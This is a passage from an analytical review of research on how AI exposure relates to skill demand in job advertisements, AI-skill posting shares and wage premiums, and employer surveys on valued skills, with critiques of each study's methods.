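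In Green's estimates for the United States, one standard deviation more exposure lowered the share of advertisements asking for digital skills by 3.4 points, management skills by 3.3, and communication and cognitive skills by 1.7 each. The estimate for social skills was close to zero. The estimated effect on the number of advertisements in the United States is also negative but not statistically significant, and the average for the ten countries is a rise of 3%. The American fall in hiring is therefore not a general result, at least for the years before generative AI.

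### Displacement and augmentation in China

A single exposure score can't separate work that AI takes over from work that it helps people do. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026) tries to separate the two using about 67 million job advertisements from two large Chinese recruitment sites for 2019–2024. It compares each firm with itself over time and controls for anything that affected a whole city in a given year.

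They began with 10,160 task descriptions from China's official dictionary of occupations. A language model labelled 62% of them routine, meaning someone could write the work down as rules, and the rest nonroutine. The economists then used text matching to find the 50 AI patents closest to each task and added up the similarities above a threshold. An occupation's total over its routine tasks is its *displacement* exposure, and its total over nonroutine tasks is its *augmentation* exposure. A firm's exposure is the average over the jobs it advertises. They could match only 46% of the advertisements to an occupation, so the exposure scores are based on about 31 million advertisements.

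The same language model read the advertisements and marked which of O\*NET's 35 skills each one called for. The economists sorted the skills into four groups and calculated each group's share of all the skills a firm mentioned. The table gives the change in each group's share, per 1,000 skill mentions, when exposure in the previous year is one standard deviation higher.

| Skill group | Examples | Average share of mentions | Displacement | Augmentation | Both combined |
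|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Critical thinking, complex problem solving, programming | 18.7% | −4 | +0.4 | −1 |
| Social | Active listening, speaking, negotiation | 44.7% | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Routine cognitive | Reading, writing, mathematics | 28.3% | −3 | No clear change | −2 |
| Routine manual | Operating and repairing equipment, time management | 8.3% | +10 | +2 | +7 |

Of these results, the abstract highlights the weaker demand for routine cognitive skills with displacement exposure and the stronger demand for analytical skills with augmentation exposure. The data show both, but displacement exposure also lowers the analytical share. That drop is at least as large as the drop in the routine cognitive share, and about ten times as large as the rise in the analytical share from augmentation exposure. With the two kinds of exposure combined, the analytical share falls. Social skills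 lose share under both, which agrees with the European brief.

The economists describe the changes as roles per 1,000 postings, but they count skills mentioned, and one posting can mention several. The effects are also very small. In the regression for analytical skills, exposure and the number of postings together explain less than 0.2% of the variation within firms and cities.

Because these are shares, the large gain for manual skills means that other skills must lose share. The manual group also, oddly, includes time management and the management of financial resources, on the grounds that they follow set procedures. Some of the group's gain may therefore have come from office jobs such as budget analyst.

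### How much of the result is in the labels

The economists classified exposure to AI as displacement or augmentation by whether a task was routine, without observing what AI did to the work. A patent for software that checks invoices therefore adds to a bookkeeper's displacement exposure even if the firm keeps the bookkeeper and gives them more clients, and a patent for software that diagnoses faults adds to an engineer's augmentation exposure even if the software does the engineer's job. The study assumes that AI replaces people in routine tasks and helps them in nonroutine ones, much as Autor, Levy and Murnane did in 2003 for ordinary computers. Language models have weakened that assumption.

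The exposure scores come from patents and job titles, and the skills come from the text of the advertisements, so the method doesn't force the results in the table. It does make a link between augmentation exposure and demand for analytical skills more likely. The score adds up over tasks, so an occupation with many nonroutine tasks has higher augmentation exposure. If a firm starts to hire more analysts, its augmentation exposure and its demand for analytical skills can both rise even if AI has no effect. Using the previous year's exposure reduces this link, but a lasting shift in hiring would still produce it.

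For displacement, the same link would make writing and calculation gain share, because a firm that hires more clerks gains displacement exposure and also mentions those skills more often. The study finds that they lose share, which makes the negative result more credible than the positive one. Chance swings like those at the imaginary hotel could still contribute, because the median firm advertises only eight jobs a year. The economists call the results correlations and stress that patents measure what AI could do, whether or not a firm uses it. They also don't estimate separate effects for the years after ChatGPT's release.

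Both kinds of exposure were associated with lower advertised salaries and lower experience requirements. If AI complemented the analytical skills in these jobs, one would expect pay to rise, so the salary results do not support the idea that augmentation makes workers more valuable.

The study also describes skill requirements as becoming shallower and more spread out, which seems to contradict the narrowing that Cantarella and colleagues and Feimi and colleagues reported. "Shallower" here means that firms mentioned more skills with low O\*NET importance ratings. These ratings appear to be fixed for each skill, so they can't show whether a job needs a given skill less than before. The greater spread is linked only to augmentation exposure and is the only result that fails the study's test of whether an unmeasured factor could explain it.

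### Longer skill lists at listed firms

Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million job advertisements from 2018–2022 by companies listed on the Chinese stock market and their subsidiaries. They measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patent applications, with each application counting for less as it aged, rather than scoring jobs for exposure. They then matched the advertisements to a European list of 13,939 skills and counted how many each firm asked for.

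Firms whose patent stock grew listed more skills. An increase of one standard deviation, about 150 patents, went with roughly 3% more skills, which is less than half a skill on an average of 12.4. The increase was similar for skills inside and outside the 2018 occupational standards for the job. Some of the extra skills entered the official standards only in 2022, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that AI helps firms anticipate what jobs will need.

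They attribute much of the rest to better-written advertisements. Firms with more AI patents described the same job more consistently and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". If that is right, a longer list of requirements may describe the same job more fully, without the job requiring anything new. This explanation fits the skills that were already standard better than the new ones.

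The evidence that AI caused the longer lists is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. They use the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, and that which examiner a firm gets is a matter of luck. But their patent stock counts applications whether or not they were approved, so it isn't clear why a lenient examiner would increase it, except by encouraging the firm to apply again. The measure also identifies firms that invent AI, as they acknowledge, and most firms that use AI buy it from someone else.

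The two Chinese studies are compatible, because a firm can list more skills in total while analytical skills make up a smaller share of them. Chen and colleagues don't report which kinds of skill grew, so their results don't show whether problem solving was among them.

### Firms that adopted AI, and firms that bought machines

Mason and colleagues tracked 4,395 firms in Australia from 2016 to 2023, classing a firm as an AI adopter if it sought AI skills in any job advertisement in 2016–2019. After adjustment for size, location and industry, the number of advertisements and the number of skills per advertisement both grew slightly faster at adopters than at other firms. Occupations exposed to AI did worse than others only at firms that had not adopted it.

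This is the opposite of what Acemoglu and colleagues found on hiring, and the difference may be due to which firms adopt AI. A firm that could afford a data scientist in 2018 was probably already expanding, and comparing growth rates doesn't remove a difference in growth that existed before adoption. Mason and colleagues also can't tell whether adopters were adding staff or replacing them with people who had newer skills. They conclude that AI augments workers, but advertisements can't establish that. Their sample is also unusual, since machinery operators and drivers account for 33% of the advertisements but 6% of Australian employment.

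*Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand* (Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder, 2026) has the best-defined before and after, though it covers automation in general rather than AI. Hellsten and colleagues followed Danish firms from 2008 to 2021 and looked for sudden large purchases of machinery, such as industrial robots. A purchase counted if it was the firm's largest, more than four times its yearly average and above 15,000 euros. About 31% of firms made one, and on average their stock of machinery roughly doubled. The study compared these firms only with others that would automate later, which avoids the problem in the Australian research of comparing adopters with firms that may never adopt.

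After automating, firms increased their demand for soft skills in managers and professionals by 8 percentage points. The skills they advertised for production workers didn't clearly change, but they hired fewer of these workers. Participation in retraining courses rose by 5 points.

The gain for managers suggests that social skills can become more important when a technology takes over other people's routine work and leaves managers to coordinate what remains. It is uncertain whether AI has the same effect, because it can also do part of the managers' own work. In Green's workplaces, AI exposure was associated with smaller increases in social skills among the exposed occupations, many of which are professional jobs.

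### Problem solving

None of these studies isolates problem solving. Green's cognitive group combines it with learning, quantitative abilities and originality. Originality, which covers creativity and developing new ideas, had the largest fall, at just under 3 points, so problem solving must have fallen by less than that relative to other workplaces, if it fell at all. The average for the whole group also depends heavily on Austria, where the estimate is −17.5 points. The average is −3.2 points across all ten countries and −1.6 without Austria. In Canada the estimate is +3.9.

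The Chinese analytical group is closer to what people mean by problem solving, and it lost the most in proportion to its size. A one-standard-deviation increase in displacement exposure cut analytical mentions by about 1.8% of their average share, compared with 1.2% for routine cognitive skills and 0.6% for social skills. These estimates don't fit well with the abstract's suggestion that AI erodes writing and calculation but spares critical thinking.

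Critical thinking and complex problem solving may still have done better than the other analytical skills, which include programming, equipment selection and troubleshooting. Where displacement exposure was higher, the analytical skills firms still mentioned had higher O\*NET importance ratings on average. Critical thinking matters in far more occupations than programming does, so firms had probably dropped more of the specialised technical skills. Where augmentation exposure was higher, the analytical share rose but the average rating fell slightly, which suggests that the small gain went mostly to specialised skills. If so, the one positive result for analytical skills in these studies may have little to do with critical thinking.

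## AI-specific skills in job advertisements

Advertisements for AI skills, which Green left out of the ten-country comparison, have grown from under 1% of job advertisements before generative AI to between about 2.5% and 10%, depending on the country and the method of counting. Most now ask for people who can use AI. Advertisements for AI skills tend to offer higher pay, but in US regions where demand for these skills grew, employment in the occupations most vulnerable to AI ended up lower than elsewhere.

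### Building AI and using it

AI-building skills are those needed to create AI systems, such as machine learning (getting software to learn from examples) and natural language processing (getting it to handle human language). AI-use skills are those needed to work with finished tools such as ChatGPT, including noticing when the output is wrong.

Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted AI-building and AI-use skills separately in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They had one of OpenAI's smaller models sort the newer skills in Lightcast's data into AI-building, AI-use and neither, leaving out general software skills. Among US advertisements in 2024 that listed any AI skill, about half listed only AI-use skills, a quarter only AI-building skills, and a quarter both. The boundary between the two types depends on the list, though.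 Mäkelä and Stephany, for example, included specialist statistical methods among AI-use skills.

In Lightcast's US worker profiles, people with degrees in computing, science, engineering or mathematics account for nearly 60% of AI-building skills, while AI-use skills are spread much more widely across fields of study.

Of the AI skills, checking AI output is probably the one that job advertisements capture worst. An advertisement for a paralegal with "attention to detail" isn't counted as requiring an AI skill, even if the job is to find errors in AI drafts, whereas one that names Copilot is. Singapore's Skills and Workforce Development Agency has proposed the term "human-AI agency" for the missing part, which covers knowing what to ask of AI, what to rely on it for and when to question its answers, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles*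 (2026).

### The share of advertisements over time

According to the OECD, employers in 14 OECD countries asked for AI skills in under 1% of job advertisements in the years before generative AI. In the United States, which has the longest data series, Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that the share rose from below 1% before 2015 to almost 5% in the first half of 2025.

Lightcast counts advertisements that include at least one skill from its own list of AI skills, which it updates every year (Our World in Data, *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*). Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* reports Lightcast's latest count, made for Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Indeed Hiring Lab instead looks for "artificial intelligence" and related keywords. Some of its recent figures appear in its *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026) and, for Ireland, in TechBuzz Ireland's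 *1 in 10 job postings now reference AI* (2026).

| Country and period | Share | What counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | 2.5% | A skill on Lightcast's AI list | Interview Query |
| US, January–June 2025 | Almost 5% | A newer AI-building or AI-use skill | Jaumotte and colleagues |
| US, end of 2025 | 4.2% | AI or a related keyword | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| US, April 2026 | 5.4% | AI or a related keyword | Indeed Hiring Lab |
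| Singapore, 2025 | 4% | A mention of AI | AsiaOne |
| Singapore, January–March 2026 | 5.3% | A mention of AI skills | AsiaOne |
| Ireland, January 2026 | About 10% | AI or a related keyword | TechBuzz Ireland |

The first two rows both use Lightcast's advertisements, but one share is about twice the other, so the difference must come mostly from which skills each list includes. The lists also change between years. Interview Query describes the 2.5% as a 55% rise in a year, which implies about 1.6% for 2024, but Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* gave 1.8% for that year. Either Lightcast revised the older figure or the 55% refers to the number of advertisements rather than their share. Comparing figures from two editions can therefore give the wrong growth rate.

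A keyword count has a different weakness, because employers can mention AI without wanting AI skills. Indeed Hiring Lab found that most mentions are general and roughly a quarter give little idea of how the job would use AI. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) cites phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". If a quarter of the April 2026 mentions were this vague, about 4% of US advertisements would mention AI in connection with the work itself.

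The consultancy McKinsey has reported a sevenfold rise in demand for "AI fluency", the ability to use and manage AI tools. The count is McKinsey's own and started from a low base. For example, a skill that rose sevenfold from 0.2% of advertisements would still appear in only 1.4%. The IMF and Singapore figures are a better guide to how common these skills are.

Growth hasn't been steady either. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of US postings that mention AI rose from mid-2020 to early 2022, mostly because of machine learning in data and computing jobs. It then fell in 2022, largely because employers cut back on hiring for those jobs, which reduced their share of all postings. It rose again from mid-2023 as employers began to ask for generative AI skills.

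The share of job advertisements that mention AI skills can rise even when the job market is weak. On the Australian job site SEEK, such advertisements rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while total advertisements fell by 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

### Spread across occupations

In Singapore, 60% of the 2025 advertisements that mentioned AI skills were for roles outside technology, most often in finance and accounting, architecture and construction, and maintenance and facilities. The data cover more than 300,000 postings a year for over 1,600 job roles. Postings for three in five of these roles mentioned AI skills, usually the ability to use particular applications and tools.

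Three in five roles have at least one posting that mentions AI, which is fewer than one would expect if employers in all roles were equally likely to mention it. The average role has about 190 postings a year. If each posting had a 4% chance of mentioning AI, the chance that none did would be $0.96^{190}$, or less than 0.1%, so nearly every role of average size would have at least one mention. Many roles have far fewer postings than the average, which explains part of the shortfall. The rest suggests that demand is still concentrated in certain roles.

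The AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Over the same period, postings for senior cybersecurity jobs grew by 65% and those for junior jobs by 5.9%. Senior and junior roles also differ in Singapore, where the share of postings that mention AI skills rose from 3.8% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2025 for middle and senior roles but stayed at about 3.4% for junior ones.

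### Whether AI skills make occupations more alike

If accountants, marketers and engineers all had to learn the same AI skills, their skill profiles would overlap more and people could change occupation more easily. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence*, looked for this overlap in ten countries, using advertisements from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor between December 2025 and May 2026. They linked two occupations whenever advertisements for both listed the same skill, and counted the skills in common. They also defined a measure of overlap that allows for the length of each occupation's list,

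$$J = \frac{\text{skills on both lists}}{\text{skills on either list}}.$$

If one occupation lists 30 skills and another lists 10, and 8 of these are the same, then $J$ is 8/32, or 0.25.

One study of job advertisements concludes that AI makes occupations more alike within a technical core and more distinct outside it. Python, SQL, machine learning and data analysis recur across the core in each country. Three groups of occupations remained when only the strongest links were kept: computing and mathematics, business and finance, and architecture and engineering. A separate analysis divided the occupations into two clusters. In one, data scientists and software developers share programming and model-building skills. In the other, managers and marketers share project management, dashboards and some AI applications. Data analysis is the only skill that connects the two clusters.

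The technical core is probably real, but the study can't establish whether AI is making occupations more or less alike, because its data are, as Hilman and Koltai acknowledge, a snapshot, covering a single six-month period. Much of the similarity also comes from how they collected the data. They searched for AI terms as well as "data science", "data analytics" and "business intelligence", so every advertisement in the sample was likely to share some skills with the others. Occupations that rarely require such skills hardly appear.

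The same search probably explains why they found 75–85% of AI advertisements in scientific and technical occupations in every country, including Singapore, where the official agency found most of them outside technology. The categories also differ, so an architect may well be technical in one classification and "non-tech" in the other.

Their claim that employers ask for AI skills most intensively at entry level is weaker still. They base it on entry-level jobs keeping the most links when they raised the threshold. But those links are raw counts of shared skills, and a level with 10,000 advertisements will list more different skills than one with 100, whatever each job requires. The Singapore figures, which are shares of postings, show less demand for AI skills in junior roles than in senior ones.

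### Whether AI terms replace routine tasks

Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, asked whether job advertisements for the same job titles mention routine tasks such as data entry less often as they mention generative AI skills more often. If advertisements for accounts assistants dropped "data entry" as they added "ChatGPT", that would suggest AI had taken over that task.

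One study's abstract reports a sharp rise in AI terms after 2021 and a decline in routine terms, but its results don't support the decline. They describe routine skills as relatively stable, and the correlations between the study's five skill groups, which include AI and routine skills, are all positive, at 0.49 or higher. If AI terms had replaced routine terms, the correlation between those two groups should be negative.

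The analysis kept only the date and description of each advertisement, so the test could not be run within job titles. The correlations compare yearly totals from 2018 to 2025. With only eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The rise in AI terms is no more reliable, because the 157,552 advertisements come from 12 different sources. These include a general collection of US jobs from 2019 and LinkedIn collections of only AI, data and business analyst jobs. If specialist collections supply more of the later years, AI terms will become more frequent even if no employer changes an advertisement. Mentions of all five groups dropped together in 2021, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of data that year. They had already divided by the number of advertisements, so a shortage alone shouldn't lower the figures, but a change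 in the mix of sources could.

The question is still worth answering, but that would take a large collection of job advertisements with consistent coverage and a comparison of each job title with itself over time.

### What the IMF counts as a new skill

Jaumotte and colleagues studied all new skills, not only AI skills, in six countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark, Brazil and South Africa). Their best-known figure, a pay premium of about 3%, applies to new skills in general.

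They call a skill new if it was barely present in US advertisements in 2010–11. With $p_{s,t}$ as the share of year $t$'s advertisements that list skill $s$, the condition is

$$\frac{p_{s,2010} + p_{s,2011}}{\sum_{t=2010}^{2024} p_{s,t}} < 0.01 .$$

A skill that is equally common every year scores 2/15, or about 13%, and doesn't count as new. A new skill must also appear in at least 100 advertisements. By this definition, about one advertisement in ten lists a new skill in the advanced economies, and about one in twenty in Brazil and South Africa.

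Under this definition, a skill's later growth affects whether it counts as new. For example, two skills might each appear in 0.01% of advertisements in both 2010 and 2011. If the first then grows more, so that its yearly shares add up to 3% and the second's to 1%, the first scores 0.67% and counts as new, while the second scores 2% and doesn't. The definition may therefore account for some of the link that Jaumotte and colleagues found between new skills and growing occupations.

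Some of the results are strange. The list of the fastest-growing new skills in Germany in 2024 includes milling cutters and industrial dishwashers, neither of which is new. They probably made the list because Lightcast's software rarely picked up these terms in the early US advertisements. Generative AI, the top entry in all four advanced economies, is more convincing.

IT accounts for more than half of new skills, and AI for nearly a third of the new IT skills, so AI makes up around a sixth of the total. The 3% premium therefore mostly reflects other skills, such as data-visualisation software, cloud services and social media management.

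### The pay premium

To estimate the premium, Jaumotte and colleagues compared the hourly pay in US and British advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Their model is, in simplified form,

$$\ln w_i = \beta\, \text{New}_i + \gamma_{n} + \gamma_{c} + \gamma_{p} + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the advertised wage and $\text{New}_i$ is 1 if the advertisement lists a new skill. The term $\gamma_n$ is a constant for the number of skills listed, $\gamma_c$ for each combination of year, industry, county and detailed occupation, and $\gamma_p$ for how the employer states the pay (by the hour or the year, for example) in each year. In effect, they compared two accounting jobs in the same industry, county and year, each with ten listed skills, where one of the ten is new in only one of the jobs. If the other job pays $30 an hour, this one pays about $30.90.

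| Advertisement lists | US premium | British premium |
|---|---|---|
| Any new skill | About 3% | About 3% |
| Four or more new skills | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| A new AI-building skill | Above 8% | 7.5–8% |
| A new AI-use skill | Close to 2% | 7.5–8% |
| A new skill unrelated to AI | About 2.5% | – |

In Britain, employers pay about the same for skills in building AI as for skills in using it. In the United States, they pay well for skills in building AI, but the wage premium for skills in using it is slightly smaller than the premium for new skills unrelated to AI.

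Controlling for the number of skills was sensible, since longer advertisements tend to be for better jobs. But the model does not control for which employer posted the advertisement. If a large accounting firm pays more than a small one nearby and is also the one that mentions Copilot, the premium partly measures the size of the firm.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment on CVs. The generated applications were randomly assigned to mention no AI skills, to claim them without evidence, or to list a certificate from a company, a professional body or a university. Applicants with AI skills had better chances of an interview. Those with a company certificate and no other disadvantages had around a 64% chance, but certificates of any kind rarely did much better than an unsupported claim. AI skills therefore seem to help the applicant, rather than only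 being more common in jobs at better employers, though the experiment measured interviews and not pay.

### The figure of 3.6% fewer jobs

Jaumotte and colleagues next examined how employment changed in places where demand for AI skills grew. They tracked employment in each US commuting zone, an area in which most residents also work, before and after AI skills first appeared in its job advertisements. They compared the changes with those in zones where AI skills had not yet appeared. The method allows for demand that rises by different amounts and at different times.

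The study sorted occupations into three groups using earlier IMF research. The vulnerable group, with about 30% of workers, has high exposure to AI but little scope for AI to assist people instead of replacing them. The second group also has high exposure but more scope for assistance, and the third has low exposure. Like the exposure scores in the other studies, these labels don't come from observing firms that use AI.

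For each extra percentage point in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills, employment in vulnerable occupations was 6.3% lower after five years than in other zones. The actual increase in demand for AI skills in these occupations was 0.57 points, so

$$6.3\% \times 0.57 \approx 3.6\% .$$

The 3.6% is therefore a prediction for a typical increase in demand for AI skills. *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, by IMF head Georgieva (2026), describes it as the difference between regions with high and lower demand for those skills. That is close, but nobody divided the regions into two such groups and measured the gap. In a zone with 100,000 people in vulnerable occupations, the 3.6% means about 3,600 fewer people in those occupations after five years than if demand for AI skills had not grown.

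The employment data run from 2013 to 2023, so a zone can show an effect after five years only if AI skills had arrived there by 2018, well before ChatGPT. The 3.6% effect must therefore come from earlier AI such as machine learning, and from a time when the AI skills in advertisements were mostly skills for building AI. It is not evidence of what happens when a region's employers start asking everyone to use chatbots.

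AI may not have caused the whole fall. Employment in low-exposure occupations was also about 4–5% lower in the first and third years after AI skills arrived. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in other occupations spilled over, as when dismissed office workers stop buying lunch in town. That's possible, but a general slowdown in those zones would produce the same result. Employment in low-exposure occupations showed no clear difference in the other years, while the decline in vulnerable occupations was sustained. This somewhat favours an AI effect. Rising rents in technology centres are another possible cause, since they could push clerical work elsewhere while software firms move in.

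They used a stronger design for new skills as a whole. They predicted each zone's demand for these skills from its mix of occupations in 2000 and from early demand in California and Britain, so that a local boom could not drive the result. Each extra percentage point in the share of advertisements with new skills raised wages by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%. However, over 2013–2023 the predicted rise in employment was 4.3% and the predicted rise in population was 5.3%, so the extra jobs may simply reflect population growth.

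New AI skills, by contrast, did not increase employment overall, and their effect on wages was insignificant. Wages in the vulnerable occupations were modestly lower two to three years after the skills appeared.

### Higher pay and fewer jobs at once

A premium compares pay between advertisements. It does not show how many people employers hire or which jobs they no longer advertise.

A hypothetical firm employs ten bookkeepers at $30 an hour. It buys AI software, lets four of them go, and trains the other six to use the software, raising their pay by 2%. When one of the six leaves, the firm advertises for a bookkeeper with AI experience at $30.60. A researcher who compares this advertisement with one from a firm without the software will find a 2% wage premium. But the firm's hourly wage bill for bookkeepers has fallen from $300 to $183.60. Its demand for workers who can use AI has risen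 from zero to six, while its demand for bookkeepers has fallen from ten to six.

The wage premium and the job losses can also fall in different occupations. A bank that hires a machine learning engineer at 8% above the usual rate may then need fewer clerks, and both effects will appear in the same commuting zone. The premium and the losses can also fall in different firms. Jaumotte and colleagues cite French research in which firms that adopt AI expand their hiring, and point out that firms without AI may lose customers and jobs to them.

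### Whether AI-use skills last

The names of particular tools seem to go out of date quickly. US postings that mention "ChatGPT" or "chatbot" fell from one year to the next, while postings that mention agentic AI (software that carries out tasks on its own) surged, according to Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*. Interview Query reports that agentic AI postings rose more than 280% between 2024 and 2025, to roughly 90,000. Lightcast added agentic AI to its list of skills for this count. Because it updates the list, the total share of postings that ask for AI skills can keep rising even if each term lasts only a few years.

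Job advertisements provide little evidence that prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for a model, boomed and faded, although it is the usual example of a skill that did. Popa and colleagues name it among the terms that rose after 2021, but they give yearly figures only for whole groups of skills. The decline of the term "ChatGPT" is better evidence that such terms fade, but it could have several causes. Employers may no longer need the skill, may now write "AI tools" instead, or may assume that every applicant has it.

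The last explanation has a precedent in Mäkelä and colleagues' finding that advertisements for AI specialists seldom ask for digital literacy. It also fits the gap between AI use and mentions of AI in advertisements. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 70% of surveyed organisations use generative AI in at least one part of the business, yet at most about one US advertisement in twenty mentions AI. Many people who use AI at work must have been hired through advertisements that didn't mention it. A term could therefore vanish from advertisements as the skill becomes universal, and a researcher who counted terms would wrongly record a fall in demand.

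The pay premium for AI-use skills should fade because it depends on scarcity. These skills are quick to acquire and, as the experiment with CVs suggests, easy to claim. *Demand for AI expertise spreads beyond SA's IT sector* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the number of candidates in South Africa who list AI skills has nearly doubled every year since 2023. Supply hasn't overtaken demand everywhere. On Indeed, there were fewer searches for AI jobs than postings for them in early 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, *Hiring demand for AI skills outpaces candidate interest*, 2026). But an accountant who can use Copilot will search for accounting jobs, so searches probably understate how many people have the skill.

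Two findings suggest that the wage premium for AI skills shrinks as the skills spread. Jaumotte and colleagues found that advertisements asking for AI skills are most common in Denmark and the United States, mainly because of AI-use skills, and that the US premium for these is about a quarter of the British one. With only two countries to compare, this could be a coincidence. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the extra pay in occupations exposed to generative AI shrinks as more people compete for each position, and eventually disappears. The study measures exposure, not whether employers ask for AI skills, so it is only indirect evidence that the premium depends on the skills being scarce.

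AI-building skills seem likely to keep their premium for longer, since they take years to learn and most people who have them come from a few technical fields. But demand for them is also tied to hiring in the technology industry, and machine learning postings dropped after early 2022 even though AI was improving fast.

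## What employers say they want and expect to want

Job advertisements leave out skills that employers take for granted, and they cover only current openings. Researchers can get past both limits by asking managers what they value and what they expect to need. Two large surveys came out in the first week of December 2026. In one, US managers rated eight skills in entry-level hires, placing communication highest and the use of AI tools lowest. In the other, large companies around the world named AI literacy as their top core skill, and more of them expected its use to grow than expected growth in any other skill. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the managers answered different questions about different workers. But neither survey is strong evidence that AI has raised demand for people with these skills.

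### Communication first, AI tools last

In August 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education and training, asked 2,500 people who make hiring decisions at US employers how important each of eight skills is in an entry-level hire. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) gives the share of employers who answered "very important" for six of the eight.

| Skill in an entry-level hire | "Very important" |
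|---|---|
| Communication | 83% |
| Civil discourse | 69% |
| Critical thinking | 68% |
| Adaptability | 65% |
| Technical or job-specific knowledge | Just over half |
| Using AI tools | 30% |

Civil discourse here means disagreeing politely with a colleague, listening to the other side and perhaps finding a compromise, so the two highest-rated skills are both social.

Lin (2026) reports in *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* that communication ranked first in every industry Gallup measured. Employers in information and in financial activities were the most likely to say that AI had affected the skills they seek, yet they too valued communication, critical thinking and civil discourse above AI skills. If AI were making communication less valuable to employers, one would expect to see it first in these two industries. But employers there may have valued communication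 more than others did to begin with, which one poll can't rule out.

*AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, Gallup, 2026) reports that 68% of employers now want different things from an entry-level hire because of AI. Only 30% give AI tools the top rating, "very important", so at least 38% have changed what they look for because of AI without giving AI tools that rating. Some of them may want AI skills but consider them less than essential. Others said that human skills such as collaboration had become more important. Employers who named AI skills mentioned writing good prompts and checking whether AI output is accurate. Checking is probably the skill that job advertisements capture worst, so the survey adds information about it.

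Employers with 500 to 999 staff were about twice as likely as those with fewer than ten to say AI had affected the skills they seek (83% compared with 42%).

Employers who rate AI skills low when hiring may still have a use for them. Courtney Brown of the Lumina Foundation told NPR that employers expect new hires to use AI, but believe that people who think critically will keep up as the tools change. Drexel LeBow's *LeBow Early Career Skills Outlook 2026* (2026), a university business school's survey of employers, also found that employers ranked communication, critical thinking and teamwork near the top, and that they typically develop AI skills after hiring people instead of selecting for them. However, in the CV experiment described in the previous section, applicants who listed AI skills got more interviews.

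Gallup also found that 34% of employers said AI had led them to hire more entry-level workers, 23% said it had led them to hire fewer, and 42% reported no effect. These are shares of employers, so they don't show whether total entry-level hiring rose or fell. If 34 of 100 employers each hired one more person and 23 each hired five fewer, the group would have hired 81 fewer people overall.

### What large companies call core

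For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,500 employers which skills are core for their workforce in 2027 and which they expect to use more by 2032. These employers span 28 industries and 55 economies and have over 24 million workers between them. They average about 16,000 workers each, so they are very different organisations from the small firms in Gallup's poll.

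Employers could choose several core skills. *ВЭФ назвал самые востребованные навыки сотрудников в 2027 году* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, lists the top ten, and webindia123's *AI literacy emerges as top workplace skill* (2026) gives the leading expectations for 2032.

| Skill | Core in 2027 | Employers expecting an increase by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 53% | 82% |
| AI, automation and data application | 52% | 80% |
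| Agility, flexibility and resilience | 46% | 63% |
| Analytical and systems thinking | 45% | – |
| Creative thinking | 42% | 62% |
| Leadership and social influence | 39% | – |
| Curiosity and lifelong learning | 39% | – |
| Teamwork | 39% | – |
| Technological literacy other than AI | 33% | 64% |
| Customer service | 31% | – |

AI literacy corresponds roughly to AI-use skills, and the second entry is closer to AI-building skills. Cybersecurity, which 68% of employers expect to use more, is outside the top ten core skills. Analytical thinking and teamwork aren't listed among the skills most often expected to grow, so the share of employers expecting them to grow is probably below 62%. The Forum still describes human skills as close behind the technological ones.

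The 82% is the share of employers who expect any increase in their use of AI literacy, so a company that plans to train all of its 16,000 staff counts the same as one that plans to train a single department. Use can also increase even if the workforce shrinks. If the first company trains everyone and then cuts 2,000 jobs, it will still use AI literacy more in 2032 than it does now.

In the Forum's job figures, employers expect AI to create more jobs than any other trend and also to displace more, for a net gain of 0.4 million jobs by 2032. That is less than 0.5% of the 89 million jobs that all trends together are expected to add. The largest gain, 11.2 million jobs, comes from growing working-age populations.

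Programming stands out among the technical skills because 24% of employers expect its use to fall. Web developers and software testers are also among the roles the Forum expects to decline fastest. In the American occupation data, by contrast, programming matters most in the jobs most exposed to AI. Both can be true, because AI's ability to do programming work exposes those jobs today and could reduce demand for the skill later.

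In the same report, more than half of growing roles combine three or more broad groups of skills, against 14% of declining roles. This can be true alongside the narrowing that Cantarella and colleagues and Feimi and colleagues inferred, because those two studies looked within occupations and this is a difference between occupations. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people work in a job that needs four groups of skills and 100 in a job that needs two, so the average worker needs three. If the first job narrows to 3.8 groups but grows to 150 people, and the second narrows to 1.9 and shrinks to 50, the average rises to about 3.3 even though both jobs have narrowed.

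### Comparing the 2025 and 2027 editions

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) used a smaller sample, surveying just over 1,000 employers with 14.1 million workers in late 2024. Analytical thinking was the top core skill, and seven in ten companies considered it essential, according to Human Resources Online's *Most in-demand core skills globally in 2025-2030*. Resilience came second and leadership third.

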